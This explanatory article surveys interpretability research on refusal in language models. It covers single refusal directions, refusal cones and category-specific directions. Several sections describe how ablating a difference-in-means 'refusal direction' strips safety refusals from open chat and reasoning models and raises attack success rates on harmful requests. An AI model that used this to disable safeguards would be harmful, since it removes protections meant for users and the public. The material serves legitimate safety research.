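# One refusal direction and multi-dimensional truth subspaces in language models

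## What is a direction in a language model, and how is one tested?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, works on long lists of numbers. Researchers have found that some of a model's behavior, and some of the information it stores about the world, corresponds to particular directions in the space of those numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) could switch a chat model's refusals off or on through one direction. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) needed two directions to account for the difference between true and false statements once they included negated statements such as "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'." The two papers may not be counting the same kind of thing, so comparing their results requires knowing what a direction is and how each claim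 was tested.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In LLaMA3-8B, the main model in Bürger and colleagues' study, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part, a small network known as a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something new and adds it to what is already there:

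x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

next x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

Layers only add to the stream, so whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer writes something that cancels it. A later layer can also add back what an experimenter has removed, which makes experiments harder.

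Researchers also have to choose which tokens and layers to examine. Attention lets a single token's activation hold information about the whole sentence before it, so one token is often enough. Bürger and colleagues used the final token of each statement at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where the activations for true and false statements were furthest apart. Arditi and colleagues used the chat-format tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply.

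### The linear representation hypothesis

A direction is a vector with its length ignored. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, and scaling either to length 1 gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network stores a feature of its input, such as the sentiment of a film review, as how far the activation extends along some direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares these directions to sliders, with each input setting a great many at once.

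An early hint that features are directions came from word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" turned out to be close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version looks false, because researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week on a circle and others that arrange numbers on a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a failed case isn't one of the features it covers.

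Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. They recount an experiment that shows why the choice of feature matters, using a model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to the model's activations could tell whether a stone was black or white with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when the classifiers instead labelled stones as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. Someone who had tested only for colour might have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

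### Finding a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is difference-in-means. Researchers run the model on two groups of inputs, average the activations within each group, and subtract one average from the other. For refusal this gives r = μ − ν, where μ is the mean activation over harmful instructions and ν is the mean over harmless ones. The vector r has both a direction and a length, and the length is the distance between the two means.

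A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the components of an activation x, adds an offset, and predicts "true" if the resulting score, wᵀx + b, is positive and "false" if not. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to reduce errors on labelled examples. The weights form a vector, so a trained probe also defines a direction.

A probe's direction need not match the difference-in-means. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain why for regression probes, which predict a number by least squares. They describe the activations by their principal components, perpendicular axes along which the activations vary independently. The probe's weight on each axis is c/(σ² + λ/n), where c is the covariance between the activations and the label along that axis, σ² is the variance of the activations along it, n is the number of examples, and λ is an optional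 penalty on large weights. With no penalty, an axis along which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny, accidental covariance. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariance alone. For a label with only two values, that covariance is the difference-in-means multiplied by a constant, so a heavily penalised probe points the same way as the difference-in-means.

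Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a direction separates two groups, such as true and false statements. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level. An AUROC of 0 also means perfect separation, but with every false statement scoring higher than every true one.

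### Removing a direction and adding one

Directional ablation subtracts from every activation its component along a direction. With r̂ for the unit vector along r, the formula is

x' = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

where r̂ᵀx is the component, a single number. Take r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). The component is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Twice r̂ is (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it from x leaves (0.8, −0.6). The component of this new vector along r̂ is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so the two are orthogonal, that is, at right angles. Arditi and colleagues ablate at every layer and every token position, which stops later layers from restoring the component.

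Activation addition adds a multiple of a vector while the model runs:

x' = x + αr

The number α sets the strength of the addition. Arditi and colleagues add r at full length (α = 1) and only at the layer from which they took it. Since r = μ − ν, adding it to the average harmless activation, ν, gives the average harmful activation, μ.

Ablation and addition are not opposites. Suppose two inputs have activations with components 2 and −1 along r̂. Ablation sets both components to 0, which erases the difference between the inputs along that direction. Adding 3r̂ changes the components to 5 and 2, which preserves the difference of 3. Replacing r̂ with −r̂ reverses the shift that addition produces, but it doesn't change ablation, because both vectors give the same product r̂r̂ᵀ.

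### Lines, subspaces and cones

Some findings involve several directions, so it matters which combinations of them are allowed. Let b1 = (1, 0) and b2 = (0, 1). All multiples of b1, positive and negative, form a line. All weighted sums of b1 and b2, with weights of either sign, form a subspace, which here is the whole plane. If the weights can't be negative, the sums form a cone, which here is the quarter of the plane between b1 and b2.

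The vector b1 − b2 = (1, −1) lies in the subspace but outside the cone, because the only weights that produce it are 1 and −1, and the cone allows no negative weights. Both the subspace and the cone have two dimensions, since each takes two basis vectors to describe.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) uses cones because it seeks a region in which every direction strengthens refusal when added. A full subspace can't meet this condition because it contains the opposite of each of its vectors.

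### Reading a label and changing behaviour

A probe with a high AUROC provides readout evidence, which means that someone can predict a label from the activations. Ablation and addition provide intervention evidence by showing that changing the activations changes what the model does. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between forming a representation and using it. A network small enough to check by hand shows how either kind of evidence can occur without the other.

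*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network that takes in a number x, computes three hidden values, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and outputs 2 × h2 + h3, which equals x. A probe could read x perfectly from h1, but the output does not depend on h1. A probe could learn nothing about x from h2, which is always 0, but adding 1 to h2 raises the output by 2. Only h3 both contains the input and affects the output.

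Trained models also have counterparts of h1. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, an older language model that predicts words from their context. A linear probe could tell from the activations whether a word began a phrase, with 85% accuracy against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. They then removed directions until no linear classifier could do better than that guess, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words barely changed, going from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing part-of-speech information in the same way cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing an equal number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so the method can detect a property that the model needs. The phrase result applies to the last stage of processing, and Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT had used the information in earlier layers. When the target word was hidden,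 as in BERT's training, removing the phrase information lowered accuracy by about 0.8 of a percentage point.

A model may still use a label even when changing its activations along a probe's direction has no effect. Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people. The probe trained without a penalty fitted its training data best but did worse on people outside that set. For pairs of people, they replaced the first person's component along the probe's direction with the second's. If the model relied on that direction, its guess at the decade of birth should have moved towards the second person's. The error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe on the same activations, with a penalty chosen for its effect under this test, reduced the error to 7.1. The model therefore did use a direction for birth year, which the unpenalised probe had missed. The experiment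 covered one language model and a numerical label, while most probes in practice sort items into classes, so it is unclear how often the problem arises elsewhere.

The gap between what a probe detects and what the model uses can also be partial. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applied Bürger and colleagues' truth probe to Gemma-2-9B under instructions to answer deceptively. The paper split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned vectors. Ablating 16 features that both the probe and the model's output were sensitive to flipped 13% of the True/False answers. Ablating 16 that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, with somewhat larger sets, the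 first two figures were closer, at 12% and 9%. Much of what this probe weights is only weakly connected to the answers.

A push that fails to change behaviour is also hard to interpret. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered a truth label perfectly, yet small additions along the fitted direction produced no ordered change in behaviour. In one arm of the experiment, the model's rate of truthful answers in the tested condition was already zero before any addition, so the test could only have detected an increase. The small additions also don't show what larger ones would do.

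*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports the opposite mismatch, where changing activations can affect the output even though probes read them poorly, though in an image model that counts objects. Copying the activation of a single object from one image into another could change the model's count at middle layers, where probes recovered the count poorly. At the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but the copying had no effect on the count.

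A direction can pass every test and still not be the model's usual route. In the three-value network, the component along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 rises and falls with the input, so the input can be read from it. Ablating the direction turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output drops from 1 to 0. Adding along it also shifts the output. Yet the signal normally runs through h3. Makelov and colleagues caution that in so small a network the labels depend on the choice of axes, and that if the axes are rotated, this direction can take over the role of h3.

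Makelov and colleagues found a less artificial case in GPT-2 Small, on sentences that the model should complete with one of two names. Replacing the whole output of one MLP's hidden units with values from a sentence with the names in the other order did not weaken the model's preference for the right name. Replacing only the component along one optimised direction within those units cut the preference by 47%. When they removed the portion of that direction that, like h1, cannot affect the output, the cut shrank to 13.5%. Under the same check, the effect of an optimised direction in the residual stream fell only from 141% to 128%, where anything over 100% reverses the preference on average. They argue that interventions on the residual stream are less prone to this illusion. Arditi and colleagues intervene there, which is some reassurance about the refusal direction, though not a guarantee.

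## What shows that a single direction controls refusal?

The main evidence comes from an experiment that Arditi and colleagues ran on 13 open chat models, which anyone can download and inspect. The models ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and came from five families whose developers used different kinds of safety training. Qwen and Yi learned from example answers, while Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. A pattern that appears in all 13 models is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's methods.

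### How the researchers chose the direction

Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful instructions from published test collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. They set aside another 32 of each as a validation set for choosing between candidate directions. They kept all of these instructions out of the final tests.

The difference-in-means between the two groups depends on the layer and chat-format token where one measures it. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens would give 32 × 5 = 160 candidate directions.

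The researchers tested each model's candidates by running the model on the validation instructions, once with the candidate ablated and once with it added. They chose the candidate whose ablation made the model least likely to refuse harmful instructions. Adding it also had to make the model refuse harmless instructions, and ablating it had to leave behaviour on those almost unchanged. They excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may represent little more than the opening words of a refusal, such as the "I" of "I'm sorry". Blocking those words would not remove whatever leads the model to refuse.

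The "single direction" was thus chosen by a search for the same effects that the final tests measured. This isn't circular, because the final tests used new instructions. But because of this selection, the experiment can show only that at least one direction in each model has these effects, not that the difference between harmful and harmless activations would work equally well at any layer or token.

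### What happened when they removed and added it

Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They computed a refusal score by checking each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". A phrase search would count gibberish as a successful answer, so they also had Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, label each reply as safe or unsafe.

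The chat models refused nearly all of these requests without intervention. Ablating the refusal direction r sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced unsafe answers. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a refusal phrase dropped from 95% to 1%.

The addition test used 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, which the models normally answer. Adding r at a single layer made them refuse. In one example, the researchers asked Gemma 7B for three ways yoga benefits physical health. The unmodified model gave a list. With r added, it declined to discuss yoga, saying "it can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

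Ablation might have reduced refusals simply by damaging the models. To check, Arditi and colleagues gave three standard tests to each model with and without r. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, ARC has school science questions, and GSM8K has school-level maths word problems. The table gives the scores for the largest model in each family before and after removing r.

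| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 |

Seven scores rose, by at most 1.5 points, and eight fell, by at most 1.4 points. General damage would have lowered most of the scores. But scores on a fourth test, TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell in all five models.

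### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

Arditi and colleagues call r necessary for refusal because the models largely stop refusing when the component along r is removed from their activations at every layer. They call it sufficient because adding r makes the models refuse instructions they would otherwise answer. These are average effects across 100 instructions, so "necessary" and "sufficient" don't have their strict logical meanings.

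One exception involves system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Llama-2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 7B with r removed had an attack success rate (the share of harmful requests it answered) of 22.6% with the system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, whose system prompt contains no such guidance, the figures were 79.2% and 74.8%. Arditi and colleagues suspect that removing r disables the refusals a model learned in safety training but leaves intact its ability to follow instructions. If so, r is necessary for those learned refusals, but a model without r can still refuse when explicitly instructed to avoid harm.

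More than one direction can pass both tests. Suppose an early layer writes a vector u whenever an instruction is harmful, a later layer writes a vector v whenever u is present, and the model refuses whenever v is present. Ablating u prevents refusal because nothing then triggers v, and ablating v also prevents it. Adding either vector causes refusal. Someone who had found only u could correctly call it necessary and sufficient in the experimental sense without knowing that v existed.

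*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of several categories of request that models decline. The directions differed geometrically, but adding any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal (declining requests that a model should answer). Several distinct directions may therefore work much like a single control.

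It is also uncertain what r represents. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction because of its effect, but say that it might represent a concept such as "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name. Their data don't separate harm from refusal, because the harmful instructions were also the ones that the models refused. In the yoga example, adding r may have led the model to treat yoga as dangerous and decline for that reason, or it may have triggered a refusal directly, with the model then adding a typical reason for refusing.

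*Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who tried to separate harm from refusal by taking a harmfulness direction from the user's instruction and a refusal direction from the tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues took all their candidate directions from the tokens after the instruction. This is only weak evidence that r is a signal to refuse, since those tokens could easily contain information about harm as well.

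Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof. They think their method of finding the direction is probably not the best one, since it relies on several rules of thumb, and they leave improvements to others. They also warn that the result might not hold for untested models, especially larger and proprietary ones.

### Does the result hold in newer models?

Tests on newer models give mixed results. The clearest support for a single refusal direction comes from small models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studied a Qwen3, a Gemma and a Llama model and found a refusal direction in each that controls how the reply opens. In the Qwen3 and Gemma models, a single intervention along that direction made every reply begin with a refusal opener. The direction can also be roughly translated into words by applying the model's final step, which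 produces the word probabilities, to the direction itself. This gives "As" for Qwen3, "Regret" and "Alas" for Gemma, and "I" for Llama.

That translation is also a reason for caution. The small-model direction lies late in the network and points towards the opening words of a refusal, so it resembles the candidates that Arditi and colleagues excluded. Control over the first word is weaker evidence than control over whether the model goes on to answer. Still, not every well-chosen direction has such an effect. In the Qwen3 model, the same study tested a direction meant to track whether the model's own answers are correct. It did not translate into any recognisable words, and pushing activations either way along it had no consistent effect.

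Reasoning models are a harder test because they write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they reply. An ordinary chat model must decide whether to refuse by the time it writes the first word of its reply, but a reasoning model can decide partway through the chain of thought. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested whether this happens in four open models. It generated five chains of thought for each request and five replies for each chain, then scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. Holding the chain of thought fixed roughly halved the average standard deviation of the scores in two DeepSeek models, and cut it from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. If the models had decided before they began to reason, holding the chain fixed would not have changed how much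 the scores varied.

So at least part of the decision comes after the tokens that the 2024 experiment examined. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore computed two directions for each model, one from the chat-format tokens at the end of the prompt and one from the chain of thought. They also changed the contrast, using only harmful or borderline requests and comparing those the model consistently refused with those it consistently answered. This makes each direction less likely to represent harm alone, although the refused requests were probably still more harmful on average.

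The next table gives the percentage of 487 new requests that each model refused, before and after ablation.

| Model | No ablation | End-of-prompt direction ablated | Chain-of-thought direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

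These falls look about as steep as the ones in 2024, but the table makes ablation look more reliable than it was. A request counts as refused in the table only if the average score across its replies is below 0.4. A model that refused half the time and complied fully the other half would average 0.5 and count as answering. On 24 requests that all four models normally refuse, the average scores after ablation were between 0.50 and 0.60 for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For the DeepSeek Llama model, the average was 0.89 with the chain-of-thought direction and only 0.29 with the end-of-prompt direction. The two directions within each model also generally had low cosine similarity, meaning they pointed quite different ways. Yamaguchi and colleagues take this as a sign that more than one direction contributes to refusal.

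Ablation also did more damage than in the 2024 models. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the four models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a set of difficult reasoning problems. Scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5–30% of the original score. These tests are harder than MMLU, ARC and GSM8K and depend more on long reasoning, so the tests may account for some of the difference. With its end-of-prompt direction ablated, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish its reply in about 40% of attempts on the 24 requests, compared with 2.4% normally, and some of its chains of thought looped endlessly or turned into gibberish.

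Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test adding the direction, so their results address only whether it is necessary for refusal. They conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability along one direction in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reaches a much more negative conclusion, that no single direction is a bottleneck for refusal in GPT-OSS-20B. It drew its test requests from a wide range of categories and counted an ablation as successful only if the reply was coherent. Ablating the end-of-prompt direction turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and ablating a direction from the last token of the chain of thought turned none. Ablating a direction averaged over the whole chain of thought removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent.

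The stricter standard for coherence explains some of the disagreement, at least for the end-of-prompt direction, because ablating it left many replies unfinished in the earlier experiment. It can't easily explain the chain-of-thought result. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiment, ablating the chain-of-thought direction left only 4.1% of attempts unfinished, and gibberish would have scored poorly on a scale that rewards specific and convincing answers. The two studies also used different requests to compute and test their directions, and may have measured them at different layers. Until someone runs both procedures on the same requests, it will be unclear whether GPT-OSS-20B lacks a usable refusal direction or the 2026 study failed to find it.

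*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also traced refusal in OLMo-3 to contributions from many attention heads, the parallel units in a layer's attention component. This finding challenges the single-direction account less seriously than the GPT-OSS-20B result does, because many heads can write to the same direction in the residual stream. GPT-OSS-20B is the largest of these newer models but has less than a third as many parameters as the largest model in the 2024 experiment, so these replications can't show whether the 2024 result holds in newer models of that size.

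## Does refusal also depend on other directions?

Arditi and colleagues showed that each model they tested has at least one refusal direction, but not how many others it might have. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues looked for more. They specified what a refusal direction should do, then used a gradient search to find vectors that did it.

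As in the 2024 selection test, ablating the vector must remove refusals of harmful requests without changing behaviour on harmless ones. Adding more of the vector must also steadily raise the probability of refusal.

The researchers ran the search on seven chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. The best single vector in each model removed refusals about as well as the difference-in-means did. On JailbreakBench, ablating these vectors gave attack success rates of 53.5–80.3%, compared with 53.1–79.7% for the difference-in-means and 0.3–9.1% with no intervention.

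In Qwen2.5 7B, only one of the difference-in-means candidates passed the selection test from the 2024 experiment. The gradient search found more refusal directions in the same model, so only one passed earlier because the list of candidates was limited.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for cones, each defined by perpendicular vectors, in which every direction met both requirements. A cone contains infinitely many directions, so they tested each cone by ablating 256 randomly drawn directions, one at a time.

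They report refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The larger cones were less reliable, because more of the sampled directions had little effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much weaker at five dimensions. Within the Qwen2.5 family, adding dimensions weakened the cones faster in smaller models. This may be because larger models have more room for perpendicular directions. Activations have 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 5,120 in the 14-billion one. Adding directions worked more reliably than ablating them. In the Qwen2.5 models, most directions still caused refusals when added, even those from high-dimensional cones.

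Part of this pattern would appear even if refusal depended on only one direction. Suppose a model refuses when the first of two numbers in its activation is high, and the second has no effect. The vectors b1 = (0.6, 0.8) and b2 = (0.8, −0.6) are perpendicular, and every vector in the cone between them has a positive first number. Adding any of these vectors therefore pushes the model towards refusal, though a vector with a smaller first number needs a larger multiple to have the same effect.

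Ablation has no such remedy. Ablating b1 from (10, 0) leaves (6.4, −4.8), so 64% of the refusal signal survives. Ablation removes a share of the signal equal to the square of the cosine between the ablated vector and the axis, here 0.6² = 0.36. If five mutually perpendicular vectors were spaced evenly around the axis, ablating any one of them would remove only a fifth of the signal.

A single axis would thus produce cones that work for addition at any size but get worse for ablation as they gain dimensions, with the weakest directions at the edges. Wollschläger and colleagues observed something close to this, including the weak edges, so we can't infer the number of mechanisms from a cone's dimension. But a single axis doesn't easily explain why four- and five-dimensional cones work for ablation at all, unless removing a quarter or a fifth of the signal is often enough to prevent a refusal.

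Another experiment suggests that the directions in a cone have somewhat different effects. The researchers sampled several directions from the four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the most effective one for each request. For comparison, they used a single direction, randomly sampled the same number of replies, and again kept the best. With few samples, the varied directions did better, as expected if different directions affect different requests. With many samples, the random variation between replies mattered more and the advantage disappeared.

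The search may have made the directions more alike because each new vector was trained to reproduce the effects of the difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues generated the target answers by ablating that direction and the target refusals by adding it. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have limited their ability to find fully distinct mechanisms.

### Why perpendicular directions may not be independent

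The vectors that define a cone are perpendicular, so ablating one doesn't change the component along another at that point in the network. But it can change that component in later layers. Suppose an activation has components 2 and 0.5 along two of these vectors, and the next layer adds 1.5 times the first component to the second, raising the second to 3.5. If the first direction is ablated before that layer, the first component becomes 0, so the layer adds nothing to the second, which stays at 0.5.

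Wollschläger and colleagues found that the difference-in-means direction in Gemma 2 2B interacts with a refusal direction perpendicular to it. They measured how strongly each direction appeared in the activations at every layer, using cosine similarity. Over 128 harmful instructions, ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how Llama 3 8B's activations shifted during further training to refuse jailbreaks. They looked for perpendicular directions within those shifts and found a dominant one that governed refusal. Smaller directions represented features such as role-playing and hypothetical narrative. These promoted or suppressed the dominant direction, so they affect refusal at least partly through it.

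To find directions that don't work through each other, Wollschläger and colleagues introduced a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ ablated, λ)

cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ ablated, μ)

where x is the activation at that layer. Ablating either direction must leave the other as strongly expressed as before, all the way through the network. In practice the search only penalised departures from these equations, and only over the first 90% of layers, because enforcing them near the end constrained the model's output too much.

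The researchers found several refusal directions that met this condition. They searched for them one at a time, requiring each to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all those already found. Each worked better than a random vector, but the later ones had weaker effects. Even the first had an attack success rate of about 36%, well below the rates for the difference-in-means direction.

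In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each additional independent direction ablated. With four or more, it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference-in-means direction alone. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

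There is good evidence that refusal doesn't depend entirely on r, the difference-in-means direction. The independent directions reduce refusals while leaving r about as strongly expressed as before, at least through the first 90% of layers. If they worked only by weakening r, they should have had no effect.

The other directions don't look like complete backups for the refusal direction r. Independence applies both ways, so ablating r leaves them in place, yet the model still answers most harmful requests. If any of them could produce refusals by itself, the model would have kept refusing.

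The results would make sense if several signals add up and the model refuses when the total passes a threshold. Suppose r contributes 7, three independent directions contribute 2 each, and the model refuses above 10. The total is 13, so the model refuses. Ablating r leaves 6, and the model answers. Ablating one of the other directions leaves 11, and the model still refuses, although it would answer a request that started nearer the threshold. Ablating two of them leaves 9, and the model answers. The experiments don't establish that refusal works this way, but the example shows how independent directions can contribute to one decision.

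### Different reasons for refusing

Those experiments used harmful requests, but models also decline requests that they can't interpret or carry out. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared eleven categories of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Seven concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. The other four cover requests that omit necessary information, have no determinate answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person.

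They computed each category's direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between category directions ranged from −0.06 (incomplete requests and a set designed to test over-refusal) to 0.92 (hate speech and help with crime). Typical values were 0.4–0.6.

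Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different prompts in the same category had average cosines above 0.95. Ten of the eleven categories shared a pool of harmless prompts, which if anything should have made their directions more similar. Subject matter isn't an obvious explanation either, since each category covered many topics.

The researchers compared the effects of adding these directions on 200 test prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. At the highest strength they tested, Gemma refused 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the benign ones, whichever direction they added. Most directions had similar effects in the other two models. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left both refusal rates close to 50%.

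Joad and colleagues describe this as a shared control knob. The evidence is weaker than the phrase suggests, because steering a model strongly enough towards refusal makes it decline nearly everything, whichever direction is used. At 30% of full strength, Gemma still refused 91–99% of harmful prompts, but its refusals of benign prompts ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction. Directions from the safety categories generally reached their maximum effect at lower strengths. These intermediate figures need some caution, because the paper describes over-refusal as rising with strength, yet the rates it reports at 10% of full strength are 20–29%, lower than the 50% that the test set should give with no intervention.

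The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. The next table covers seven categories in Gemma. The third column shows how many refusals in each category remained after the researchers ablated a single direction derived from safety prompts. For the last column, they added each category's own direction while Gemma processed harmful requests that it already refused, and a language model classified Gemma's reasons for refusing.

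| Category of request | Cosine with the general safety direction | Refusals left after ablating a safety direction | Most common reason given when the category's direction is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 0.73 | 0% | Safety or ethics (88%) |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0% | Safety or ethics (72%) |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 6% | Safety or ethics (100%) |
| No determinate answer | 0.31 | 45% | The model's limits (92%) |
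| Needs an ability the model lacks | 0.30 | 45% | The model's limits (100%) |
| Treats the model as a person | 0.23 | 45% | The model's limits (100%) |
| Missing information | 0.13 | 34% | The request is unclear (76%) |

When Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady, adding the "treats the model as a person" direction made it reply that it was not a person and could not act in the real world. Adding a safety direction made it reply that stealing is illegal and immoral. The difference was smaller in Llama and Qwen, where even the "person" direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

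The third column shows that ablating one safety direction removed more than half of the refusals in every category, including those unrelated to safety, so refusals have something in common. But a third or more of the refusals in the four non-safety categories remained, so those refusals don't depend only on what is shared.

The result was very different when Joad and colleagues ablated the category directions themselves. They used 227 requests that Gemma normally refused, drawn from all the categories. Ablating any one of the eleven directions turned at most 14.1% of these refusals into answers, and most of the ablations had almost no effect.

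The squared-cosine rule explains how a direction can be effective when added but not when ablated. Suppose a category direction has a cosine of 0.6 with a shared refusal axis. Adding enough of it can supply any amount of the shared signal, but ablating it removes only 36% of that signal. Location may also matter. This study used one layer and token position for all of a model's category directions, while the 2024 experiment searched for the location where ablation worked best.

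Ablating the direction for the general safety category turned only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals into answers, but ablating a direction from another selection of prompts in the same dataset turned 75.8%. This difference is hard to explain because directions from different samples of that dataset generally had cosine similarities of about 0.98, which would suggest nearly identical effects. High cosine similarity between two directions evidently doesn't reliably predict that ablating them will have the same effect.

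The study also tested directions computed from a mixture of all the categories, to see whether these captured a common component. In its main table, a mixed direction turned 69.5–87.1% of refusals into answers across the three models, but those figures match results that the appendix lists for other selections of prompts. For prompts spread evenly over the categories, the appendix lists averages of 27–46%. Gemma's average is still about three times its best result for any single category, so the results still support a shared component, but less strongly.

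### What the categories share

Sparse autoencoders provide more evidence for a shared component. For each category, Joad and colleagues looked for features that were active more often on harmful requests the model refused than on benign requests it answered. Combinations of these features closely reproduced the category directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.85–0.97. In Gemma, adding the average of a category's ten top-ranked features increased refusals, while adding random features had a much weaker and less regular effect.

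The researchers then ranked the 16,384 features at each of three layers in Gemma and kept the top 1,000 for each category. Any two categories had 731 to 977 features in common. The paper also reports that 878–893 features appear in all eleven lists, but this can't be right, because features common to all the lists can't outnumber those common to any two. The pairwise overlap is still large, though some of it may come from the comparison group, because a feature that is rarely active on the harmless prompts gets a higher score in all ten categories that share them.

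A language model labelled each feature based on the prompts that activated it most. Some features, including one labelled "harmful content requests", were prominent in every category. Others, such as features for transcribing audio or predicting exact future events, appeared only in particular categories. The labels are loose, since one feature's label was about harmful public messages when based on all the data, but about unsupported media when based only on requests beyond the model's abilities. Two categories can therefore share a feature without the model refusing both for the same reason.

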